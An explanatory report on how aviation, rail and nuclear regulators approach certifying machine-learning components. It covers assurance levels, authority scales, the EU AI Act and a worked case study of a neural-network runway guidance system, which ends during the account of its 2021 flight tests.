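# Machine learning in aviation, rail and nuclear plants: certification, verification and operator trust

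## How safety-critical industries approve software, and what machine learning changes

In aviation, rail and nuclear power, a company may put safety-related software into service only after someone has shown, to a stated standard, that it is safe enough for its job. This approval is called certification in aviation, acceptance in rail and licensing in nuclear power. The approval methods were developed for programs that people write line by line. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit those examples.

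A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, together with the data processing it needs. Aviation drafts use the term "machine learning constituent" for the same thing. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system in service, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, train driver or reactor operator. The operating organisation is the airline, railway or utility.

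### The steps of an approval

Engineers begin by listing a system's functions and working out what would happen if each one stopped, or did the wrong thing without warning. Then they grade the consequences. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the grades come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classes a failure as minor if, for instance, it would add slightly to the crew's workload, and as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. A failure that would leave the pilots too overloaded to do their tasks accurately is classed as hazardous, one step below catastrophic.

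The grade determines how rare the failure must be and sets the assurance level, which is the amount of evidence the developer must provide.

If a train's doors open while it is moving, someone may fall out and die, so the grade is high. Engineers write requirements, one of which might be that the doors shall stay locked whenever the train is in motion. Designers assign that requirement to a module, programmers write the code that implements it, and testers write cases that check it. Someone records the link at every stage. This record provides traceability, which lets an assessor start from a requirement and find the code, or start from a line of code and find the reason it exists.

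Tests based on requirements can miss code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that ran during the tests. If a branch never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, treats requirement-based tests and visible program structure together as the basis for claiming that software does what its developers intended and nothing else.

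At the end, an authority or an independent assessor decides whether to accept the result. On European railways, the developer presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the new edition of the European standard for signalling electronics, prescribes the structure of the safety case and includes an independent safety assessment.

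All this paperwork substitutes for exhaustive testing. Developers of simple systems could once find their mistakes by testing everything. For complex systems, the FAA explains, that is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Much of the confidence in a complex system therefore has to come from the rigour of its development process. Nuclear regulators came to the same view. In a common position published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), they state that testing the finished code cannot be the whole of the assessment, since the quality of the specification, design and coding also matters.

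### The scales, and what their numbers cover

Aviation has assurance levels A to E, rail has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and nuclear plants have safety classes. The rows below match these levels and classes only by rank, so a level C function in an aeroplane is not equivalent to a SIL 2 function on a train.

| Aviation: consequence and level | Aviation: average probability per flight hour | Rail: level | Rail: tolerable hazard rate per hour | Nuclear: class |
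|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, A | 10⁻⁹ or less | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Hazardous, B | 10⁻⁷ or less | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| Major, C | 10⁻⁵ or less | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 |
| Minor, D | 10⁻³ or less | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | |
| No safety effect, E | no target | | | |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. The aviation figures are the FAA's, and the rail figures appear in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom. In that paper's example, the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes) is at SIL 4 and door management at SIL 3.

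European rail law adds two design targets, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) defines. The target is "highly improbable", or at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, where a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people. It is "improbable", or at most 10⁻⁷ failures per operating hour, where a failure would typically affect very few people. The European Union Agency for Railways' guide to the regulation (2022) gives a derailment as an example of the first case and a door that opens by itself as an example of the second.

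Nuclear figures often use a different unit, failures per demand, because the system that shuts a reactor down sits idle for nearly all of its life and what matters is whether it works when needed. British practice has treated one failure in 10,000 demands as the best figure anyone can justify for a computer-based safety system, while allowing for a better one if software engineering improves.

Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A software error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. The European Union Agency for Railways therefore applies the numerical target only to random hardware failures. For software, it treats the integrity level as a label for a group of methods that give appropriate confidence when developers use them well, so SIL 4 in the table does not mean that software has been measured to fail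 at most once in ten thousand years. Aviation works in the same way. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute found no quantitative accounting for software reliability in the safety assessment, only an implicit assumption that the prescribed process is good enough.

For railways, the assumption began as expert opinion because nobody had enough operating hours to check it, according to *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019). Short, a retired engineer, later added up the hours. On-board units of the European train control system and four makes of interlocking had run for about 7.1 × 10⁸ equipment hours with no accident from an unsafe failure. Counting zero accidents as one, to be cautious, gives a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is close to the strict end of SIL 4, but the standards concern unsafe failures rather than accidents, and most unsafe failures hurt nobody. Short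 had first-hand accounts of two or three unsafe failures but could find almost no published data on them. He estimated the hours from manufacturers' data sheets and some assumed growth rates.

The record is encouraging but patchy, and it covers conventional software written by engineers who followed the practices described in the standards. Developers who cannot follow those practices cannot use it as evidence for their own software.

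### Neural networks and training

Most of the debate about approval concerns neural networks. A neural network is a calculation in layers. Numbers enter at the input layer: the brightness of each pixel in a picture, perhaps, or the weight of an aircraft and the wind around it. Every node in the next layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function:

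output = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The a's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. A common choice for f turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute illustrates this with a toy network of three inputs, three hidden layers of six nodes each and two outputs. It has 102 weights, and networks that process images have far more.

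A computer sets the network's weights automatically during training. In supervised learning, the kind that aviation regulators consider first, engineers assemble examples for which they know the right answer. They run an example through the network and score the error with a formula, the loss function. Back-propagation then calculates how the loss L would change if each weight went up or down a little. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers hold some examples back to test the network on inputs that were not used to set the weights.

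Developers can freeze a trained network's weights and install it like any other software. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be frozen networks, because a network that kept changing in service would no longer be the approved version.

### Where the old methods stop working

The first difficulty is writing the requirements. A developer can write down what a door lock must do, but it is much harder to write down what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian. In practice, the labels in the training data define the network's intended behaviour. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. It may be incomplete, and it is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the network will receive in service. A reviewer can notice that a written requirement omits snow, but must know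 to look for snow to notice that it is missing from a million pictures.

This is why the operating domain, the stated set of conditions in which the developers intend a component to work, matters so much. Engineers often call it the operational design domain, a term from the car industry, where it covers things like road types, speeds and weather. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a simple case from a factory, where a model checks photographs for faulty welds. The domain includes a range of brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of the part by up to 5 millimetres. A few such ranges cannot describe the conditions on a runway or a railway line in winter. Conventional software also has limits of use, but an engineer can read the code to find out what it will do beyond them. A network still produces an answer outside its domain, even though no one decided what that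 answer should be.

Machine learning also breaks traceability, the link from each requirement to the code that implements it. An assessor can print out every weight in a network without learning why any of them has its value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the weights as uninterpretable to humans, which limits any direct link from a requirement to its implementation. The whole requirement shapes the training data, and training sets all the weights together, so the assessor cannot trace part of the requirement to a particular line of code.

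Engineers can still measure structural coverage for a neural network, but the result is worthless. A program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. Almost every node takes part in every computation, whatever the input, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. In ordinary software that score would mean that the tests had reached every part of the program, but here it shows only that the program ran. Coverage is also supposed to expose code that serves no purpose, yet most of the nodes in an unpruned network might contribute next to nothing and still count as covered. Engineers can often prune more than 90% of a network with minimal effect on its performance, a process that the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute compares to removing dead code.

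A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so randomness does not explain the difficulty, though people sometimes blame it. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute cites experiments in which changes to an image that no human could see were enough to degrade a network's performance, so Bezzecchi and colleagues are too generous in expecting consistent responses to similar inputs. Such results also weaken human review, on which the higher assurance levels rely heavily, because a reviewer's judgement of which inputs are alike may not match how the network treats them.

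Machine learning also affects backup systems. Aircraft designers run the same software on several independent computers so that the function survives when one computer breaks, but all the copies share any error in the software. Designers accepted this because they assumed the software was good enough. They lack the usual grounds for assuming that about a learned component, and if one copy of a network misreads fog, the other copies will misread it too.

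The measured accuracy of machine learning models does not show that they are safe enough. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the typical accuracy target for AI models at 80 to 99%. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives an error rate of about 0.01 for the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, on a lenient test that counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right. At that rate, a train camera taking ten pictures a second would produce 360 wrong answers an hour. A wrong answer about one picture is not in itself a hazard, since the system can compare successive pictures and consult other sensors, but this error rate is still enormously far from the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

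In April 2021, SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formally set out these problems in a joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It reviews the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, and whether they suit machine learning. Besides the problems above, the concerns included explainability, unintended behaviour, and how a component with statistical error figures fits with the conventional systems around it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the conclusion was that traditional assurance methods are not sufficient on their own. The computer that runs a network and the code that loads it must still meet the old standards in full. Five years later the statement is mainly of historical interest, because the committee that wrote it went on to draft a standard in response.

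### Trust, reliance and the operator

Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that a system will do its job when failure could cause harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, or letting the system act, without checking. The two usually go together, but an operator can have one without the other. A controller who doubts a conflict alert may follow it anyway because there is no time to do anything else, and a driver who trusts an obstacle detector may still look out of the window because the rules require it.

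Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, which matters more than its average reliability. If a detector works well in daylight and badly in fog, a driver with calibrated trust will rely on it in daylight and watch more closely in fog. "Fostering deep trust in AI", as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put it, is the wrong goal for operators, because deep trust in a system that deserves only moderate trust leads them to miss its errors.

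Operators matter to an approval because the safety argument often relies on them. In European rail rules, the operator is formally outside the technical system, and the design targets do not cover human error in operation. Yet the European Union Agency for Railways lets an analyst count a human action as a barrier that stops a failure from becoming an accident. When the driver is the barrier against a learned component missing an obstacle, the argument holds only if the driver has not come to trust the component too much.

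Pilots do not read the autopilot's source code. With conventional software this hardly matters, because other people have read the code, traced it to its requirements and persuaded an assessor. Pilots trust the software because of that process and their own experience of using it. The process is incomplete for a learned component, because nobody can read the intent from its weights. Operators cannot inspect such a component, and engineers can do so only in part. Operators' trust could rest on evidence about the data and tests, the limits designers place around the component, the regulator's approval, or the operators' own training. These grounds are very different, and some will justify more trust than others.

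### What is in use in late 2026

All of these industries already use learned components, mostly for functions well below the top of the table. In aviation, they support airline operations but have yet to take over flight-critical roles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard it as a pathfinder. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reported in September 2026 that railways use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, such as predicting faults in track circuits and point machines. Nuclear plants have disclosed the least. Their publicly known uses are in support work such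 as maintenance and document search, outside the systems that shut a reactor down. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide for British inspectors of those systems, is due for its next major review in December 2026.

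## Deciding what a learned component may do

Before anyone collects data, the developer has to settle what the component is for, how much harm its failure could cause, and what it may do without a person's approval. The answers determine how much evidence an assessor will want and which data are worth collecting.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes an order for this work in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance, not law. Applicants first list the people who will use the system, with their responsibilities and assumed training. They then record each user's goals and the high-level tasks that involve the system, such as descending the aircraft. From this they write a concept of operations, which uses scenarios to describe who does what and under which conditions. It must include scenarios where the system works badly. Engineers also break the functions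 down until they reach the item that will hold the trained model. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities also ask applicants which uses they rule out.

### Scales of authority

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. EASA's scale builds on a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, which divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A machine can take over any of these to some degree. The examples in the table are EASA's.

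| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Sorting incoming information, or predicting from it |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Proposing a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for landing once the pilot has decided |
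| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A "virtual co-pilot" in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can override it after an alert | Limited | One person supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | |

A system takes the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and applicants unsure between two levels should assume the higher one. The 2024 paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. A third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, also explores Level 3.

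European and American regulators differ most in how they describe these systems at Level 2B. EASA describes this level as collaboration towards a shared goal, with "shared situation awareness", though it adds in a note that the software has only a representation of the situation. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* rejects this sort of language because a pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may wrongly expect it to fail the way a colleague would. In the FAA's view, AI can perform autopilot functions, but it cannot be a co-pilot and is not accountable for anything. The people who design and maintain it are responsible for its behaviour, unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere. The roadmap also avoids mentioning trust in AI.

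The FAA has the stronger argument, but EASA's scheme includes a useful rule that doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Each task may belong to the pilot or the system, but never to both at once. In EASA's example of a shared descent, the system manages the speed while the pilot handles attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. At Level 2B the division can change during the flight, so the pilot must always know whether the system is controlling the throttles.

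The grades of automation (GoA) that the International Electrotechnical Commission defined for urban rail lines describe the whole train. At GoA1 a driver drives, and protection equipment brakes the train if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal. At GoA2 the train runs automatically between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track and takes over when something goes wrong. At GoA3 a member of staff on board deals with emergencies, but nobody has to watch the track. At GoA4 the train runs with no staff on board.

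A train can run at a high grade of automation without machine learning. The Copenhagen Metro has run at GoA4 since 2002 using conventional software, on tracks closed to the public. On an open line, an unstaffed train also needs to detect people and fallen trees, a task well suited to a learned component. The same detector could instead sit in the cab of a GoA2 train and only warn the driver, so the train's grade is not enough to establish what the component is allowed to do.

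The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out a five-level scale for AI use, which it calls notional, in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Level 0 means no AI. Level 1 covers uses that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control, and Levels 2 to 4 cover uses that could. At Level 2, a person vets the algorithm's recommendations and carries them out. At Level 3, the algorithm decides and acts while a person oversees it, and at Level 4 it does so without human oversight.

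The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system acts without waiting for a human when a measurement crosses a limit. The NRC calls this automation because engineers set the limit and the response in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does.

### Why authority and consequence need separate grades

The NRC's scale combines authority and consequence in one number, so a system's level can misdescribe its authority. Software that files routine paperwork with nobody checking it would count as Level 1 because it cannot affect plant safety, even though the NRC's heading for Level 1 is human decision-making assisted by a machine. This mismatch does little harm in a planning document, but the scale would be a poor basis for deciding how much evidence to demand.

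A component with hardly any authority can be very dangerous. An attitude indicator only shows pilots whether the aircraft is level, but in cloud, a wrong indication on every display can lead them to fly a sound aeroplane into the ground. By contrast, a learned controller for the cabin lighting could run at Level 3B without hurting anyone.

EASA therefore grades authority and criticality separately, and both affect how much of its guidance applies. At first, it will not accept any learned component with items at assurance level A or B, however little authority the component has. The highest level allowed is C, as in the draft aviation standard, or D if the model learned from unlabelled data.

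A component's authority can still affect the consequence grade, because the analyst may count a pilot who reviews every suggestion as a barrier and grade the failure as less severe. This is justified only if the pilot has enough time and independent information to recognise a bad suggestion. Otherwise the component is making the decision, even if the procedure assigns it to the pilot, and the analyst should not count the pilot as a barrier.

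### Frozen or still learning

The developer must also choose whether the component will change after approval. The FAA calls a component that stays fixed "learned AI" and one that keeps adjusting in service "learning AI". The developer of a fixed component can retrain the model on data recorded in service, but every new version needs its own assurance, which limits how often the developer can release updates.

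A component that keeps learning has no single version to assess, so the developer would have to show that the learning process is safe whatever data come in. The FAA warns that such a component may pick up anomalous or inaccurate information, or patterns that do not generalise, and perform worse as a result. In a fleet, each aircraft would soon carry its own version, so a good record on one would be weak evidence about the rest. The FAA regards these systems as a research topic and thinks they may need new rules, such as recurrent certification, while EASA's 2024 guidance does not cover them.

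A frozen model can become outdated as its surroundings change. A railway may install new lighting or cut back the trees along the line, and the model will not have been trained on the new view. The FAA would handle this through the existing safety monitoring of aircraft in service. Freezing still seems the right choice for now, because it at least gives engineers a stable version to measure against.

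### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or because Annex III lists its use. The technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

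These duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, and includes the rail interoperability directive and, in the 2024 text, the civil aviation regulation as far as it concerns drones. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the provisions that apply to machinery, which moved into Section B this year: Article 6(1), which classifies systems as high-risk; Article 60a, which allows countries to permit testing in real conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. On that reading, a train maker does not have to show an assessor that a learned component meets Section 2 of Chapter III.

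Article 106 for rail and Article 108 for aviation require the European Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it writes rules about AI safety components. Article 108 covers airworthiness and air traffic management as well as drones, so it includes the crewed aircraft that Annex I leaves out. "Take into account" is loose wording, and its effect depends largely on how the sector regulators interpret it. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for the aviation domains in Article 108, which it intends to extend to other domains later.

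The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends both the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Section A. For makers of trains and aircraft, the timing of the Section 2 requirements depends on the sector rules, not on either of these dates.

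Annex I lists no nuclear safety law, and no article passes the requirements on to nuclear regulators. But Annex III includes safety components used in the supply of electricity, and the National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses with the December 2027 date. A learned component that protects a reactor in the EU might therefore have to satisfy the Act directly, as well as the nuclear licence, while a similar component in an airliner would not. Someone will have to decide case by case what counts as a safety component, and a tool that only helps to plan maintenance probably does not.

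### Three functions worked through

Suppose a network suggests cruising altitudes that save fuel, based on the aircraft's weight and the forecast wind and temperature. The pilot reviews each suggestion, asks the controller for clearance and sets the altitude, so the network is at Level 1B on EASA's scale. If the network produces nothing, the pilot plans the flight as before. A poor suggestion wastes fuel. If the network suggests an altitude above the aircraft's limit, a conventional flight computer flags it and the pilot has to reject it, which adds slightly to the workload. These failures are minor, so assurance level D is enough as long as the function stays this narrow. If the airline also used the network for descents over mountains, it would still be at Level 1B, but level D would no longer be enough because a wrong altitude could kill everyone on board.

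The second function is an early warning for a reactor coolant pump, which pushes water through the core to carry heat away. A model compares the pump's vibration, bearing temperature and motor current with their usual pattern and alerts staff weeks before a likely failure. It would be Level 1A on EASA's scale. On the NRC's scale, it is Level 1 if engineers use it only to plan maintenance and Level 2 if it recommends that operators reduce power. If the model misses a failing pump, conventional protection still shuts the reactor down as the coolant flow drops, so the plant's safety does not depend on the model.

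If the utility began to inspect its pumps less often because it had the model, staff would be trusting the absence of a warning, and the analyst would have to grade the consequence again. The model should also be frozen, because one that kept learning from the pump might learn as normal the slow wear it is meant to detect.

The third function is obstacle detection on a GoA4 train. A camera watches the track, and the system applies the emergency brake when it detects something. This corresponds to Level 3B, because staff in a control centre could not react in time. Missing a person can be fatal, and missing a lorry could derail the train and kill many people, which points to the stricter of the two European design targets. False detections matter too, since emergency braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. Part of an operating domain for this detector could look like this:

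| Condition | Inside the domain |
|---|---|
| Line | Fenced suburban line without level crossings |
| Clear view ahead | At least 300 m |
| Speed on dry rails | Up to 80 km/h |
| Speed on slippery rails | Up to 70 km/h |
| Light | Daylight, or night with headlights on; no sun within 10° of the camera's axis |
| Weather | Rain up to 10 mm per hour; no falling snow |
| Obstacles | People, large animals, vehicles, and objects at least 30 cm high |
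| Outside these limits | The train stops and waits for staff |

The speed limits come from the stopping distance, d = vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a train at 80 km/h stops in about 280 metres, which is within the clear view. On slippery rails the deceleration might fall to 0.7 m/s², and the same train would need 386 metres. Slowing to 70 km/h on those rails would reduce the distance to 299 metres, which is barely within the clear view, and a real design would need more margin. EASA expects an operating domain to include dependencies like this, where the permitted range of one condition depends on another.

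The learned component needs its own, finer domain. EASA uses the term "operational design domain" only for this one, which is confusing because the car industry uses it for the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the German Aerospace Center that produces both domains as tables, with the range and distribution of each condition's values. The paper applies the method to a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network compresses tables too large for existing avionics. The result was more detailed than earlier domains for the same use, but it may still omit some conditions.

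For the train, part of this work is calculating how large an object will appear in the camera image. If the camera's focal length is 4,000 pixels, an object of height h at distance d appears 4,000 × h/d pixels tall. A standing adult 300 metres away is about 23 pixels tall. Someone lying across the rails, 30 cm high, is 4 pixels tall, which is probably too small for any network to recognise. More training data would not help, so the designers need a longer lens, another sensor or a slower train. They can work this out before they collect any images.

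## Building the evidence during development: data, training and traceability

Assessors cannot trace a neural network's weights to its requirements as they can trace ordinary code, so EASA proposes learning assurance, a set of planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven development process. Learning assurance applies only to the learned component, alongside existing standards for the surrounding software and hardware.

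Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left side, code at the bottom and tests running up the right side. In two joint projects, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, turned the V into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence. Developers train and verify a model, then convert it for the onboard computer and verify it again. EASA's guidance and the draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, share these basic stages.

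| Step | Objective | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the component must do, and in which conditions | Requirements for the model, its data and the software that runs it |
| Data management | Collect and label examples that match the operating domain | Training, validation and test sets, with their history |
| Learning process management | Choose measures, targets and candidate models in advance | Training plan |
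| Training | Find a model that meets the targets | Trained model and a record of the experiments |
| Verification of the trained model | Measure performance on unused data and study the errors | Test results and error analysis |
| Conversion | Make the model run on the onboard computer | Executable model |
| Verification of the converted model | Check that it still performs as required, and fast enough | Second set of test results, with timing and memory use |
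| Independent check of data and learning | Confirm that the team used the data as planned | Review record |

After these steps, engineers check the whole system against its requirements in the conventional way.

### The runway guidance project

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Daedalean took a landing aid for light aircraft through the W-shaped development process in a year-long study with the FAA. The system was a prototype and the study is now five years old, but the paper reports failures and error figures as well as successes.

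A camera under the wing takes six pictures a second. One network finds runways in the whole picture. A second network receives a 128-by-128-pixel square cut out around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers that fix the runway's outline, such as the coordinates of the point where its two sides would meet if extended. Conventional software then looks up the runway's real width in a database and works out where the aircraft is. It needs the width because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away. A filter then smooths the estimates from successive pictures.

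The second network consists of four networks with the same design, trained from different starting weights. The system averages their outputs and treats differences between them as a sign of uncertainty.

### From requirements to labelled data

Some requirements apply to the program that runs the network, which must produce an answer in under 5 milliseconds. Others list the images that the network must handle, which show runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away, on a descent angle between 2.5 and 8 degrees, within set ranges of brightness, contrast and sharpness. The team uses this list to decide what data to collect. If the list omits a condition, nobody photographs it or tests for it, so the mistake can go unnoticed through every later step. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that a list of explicit conditions may miss things that are hard to describe.

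The team recorded landings at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. People labelled more than 200,000 pictures from these recordings by marking the runway in each. This took about 20 seconds a picture, or some 1,100 hours in total. The team added 30,000 computer-generated pictures. These have exact labels and can show situations that are hard to capture in flight, but a network may learn quirks of the rendering that no real camera produces.

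Consistent labelling errors do more harm than random ones. If annotators place a runway edge a little too far left in some pictures and a little too far right in others, the errors largely cancel out during training, but if they always place it too far left, the network learns to do the same. Testers won't notice, because they compare the network's answers with labels that contain the same mistake.

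Daedalean therefore separated the people who label the data from the people who use the labels. An inspector from the development team checks a random sample from each batch and must accept or reject the whole batch, because correcting only the mistakes found in the sample would leave the rest in place. Some mistakes still got through. When the team reviewed the network's largest errors, it found that one came from a wrong label and the network's output was correct.

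The team also had to check whether the data covered the operating domain. One way is to divide each condition into ranges and count how many combinations of ranges appear in the data. Three conditions with ten ranges each give 1,000 combinations, and in one such count about 700 contained at least one picture. The empty ones were situations too dangerous to fly just to take pictures. This counting test is weak because a single picture is enough to fill a combination. The data should also match how often each situation occurs in service, but the project did not check this stricter requirement.

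### Keeping the test data separate

Developers divide their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to choose among versions of the model. They do not use the test set until the end. They need a separate test set because each choice based on the validation results fits the model a little more closely to the validation examples. After enough rounds, they have in effect trained on the validation set too.

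The classic failure is leakage, where test examples, or near-copies of them, end up in the training data. This happens very easily with video. At six pictures a second, consecutive frames of a landing are almost identical, so a random split puts one in the training set and a near-copy in the held-out set. Balduzzi and colleagues knew their randomly chosen validation pictures had this problem, and they built other validation sets from complete landings and from runways the network had never seen. The table shows the error in the measurement that locates the near end of the runway, after 275 rounds of training.

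| Held-out pictures | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of pictures (pixels) | Errors within the network's own margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training landings | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New landings at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New landings in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New landings at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

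The median error was about eleven times higher on unfamiliar runways than on random frames. A developer who reported only the random split could have nominally followed the steps and still given a very misleading account of the network's accuracy.

The last column may be more worrying. The network estimates a margin of error for each answer, and about 68% of the errors should fall inside these margins if they are accurate. Only 27% did on unfamiliar runways, so the margins were far too narrow there, and the network was also less accurate. Both the filter that smooths the position and the check for unfamiliar pictures use these margins.

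The project never had a labelled test set, because the system was still in design and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. The team used the validation data instead. It calculated a performance guarantee by assuming that a test set of a million pictures would give the same results as the validation set, and it left out one runway where the errors were biased. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate the method, but the resulting guarantee isn't evidence about this network.

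### Training and the chain of records

Before training starts, the team has to decide how it will measure success and what score the model needs. Otherwise, the team may be tempted to adjust the target to whatever the model achieves.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe, in simplified form, four experiments on the network that finds runways. In the first, the error on the training pictures kept falling while the error on the validation pictures rose. The network was overfitting, or memorising its examples. In the second, the team used a simpler network and more artificial variation in the pictures, but the network did poorly on both sets. In the third, they changed the size of the training steps over time, which brought the two errors closer together, but neither reached the target. The fourth version, with still more varied pictures and smaller steps, met the target.

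Daedalean records the settings and the random numbers used at the start, so another team could repeat all this. It keeps every recording, batch of labels, data set and model in a store that allows no changes or deletions. Each item carries its own digital fingerprint and those of the items that went into it, so an assessor can trace the model on the aircraft back to the flights that supplied its pictures.

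This restores part of the traceability that machine learning breaks, but it shows only where the model came from. The fingerprints use MD5, an old method that detects accidental damage but is weak against forgery.

### Verifying the model, converting it and verifying it again

Verification of the trained model should go beyond an average score. Balduzzi and colleagues sorted the largest errors by cause and found that they came mainly from very distant runways, runways closer than the system's limit, and wrong labels. They concluded from the results on unfamiliar runways that the network had memorised some features of the runways it trained on. To fix this, they suggest training on more runways, using a simpler network or adding more variation to the training pictures.

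They also checked which parts of a picture the network used by blurring one small square at a time and measuring how much the estimated position moved. Blurring the runway's edges and corners, or the horizon, had a large effect, while blurring the surrounding fields generally had little. This makes it less likely that the network has learnt a shortcut, such as recognising a particular hangar, but the team acknowledges that it cannot prove the network will generalise. They did not test robustness to small disturbances, though they list this testing as part of a full process.

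Developers must still convert a verified model before it can fly. They train it on racks of graphics processors, but it has to run on a small onboard computer. During the conversion, they may store the weights with fewer digits, remove connections that contribute little, merge calculations and translate the model into another format. Any of these steps can change the model's answers, and a small change matters most where the model was already close to a wrong decision. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the converted model keep the performance shown in development. Developers usually check this by running the converted model on the same data sets as the original and comparing the results, then measuring its speed and memory use on the real hardware.

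The Daedalean project hardly tested this step because the prototype flew with a graphics processor similar to the development hardware. The team converted the model's format but did not need to shrink the model. Even so, the onboard computer was slow enough to cause problems in flight.

In the last check, reviewers look back over the whole process and confirm that no test data reached the training set, that any changes to the data appear in the analysis, and that the data still match the requirements. Cima and colleagues note that a team may evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control, because choosing the best model there weakens the final result in the same way as choosing it on the validation set.

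### The flight tests and what followed

On 31 March 2021, the team flew a modified Cessna 182 in Florida with FAA staff on board. Balduzzi and colleagues report eighteen approaches over two flights. On the first approach, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. The training data already included 25 landings on that runway.

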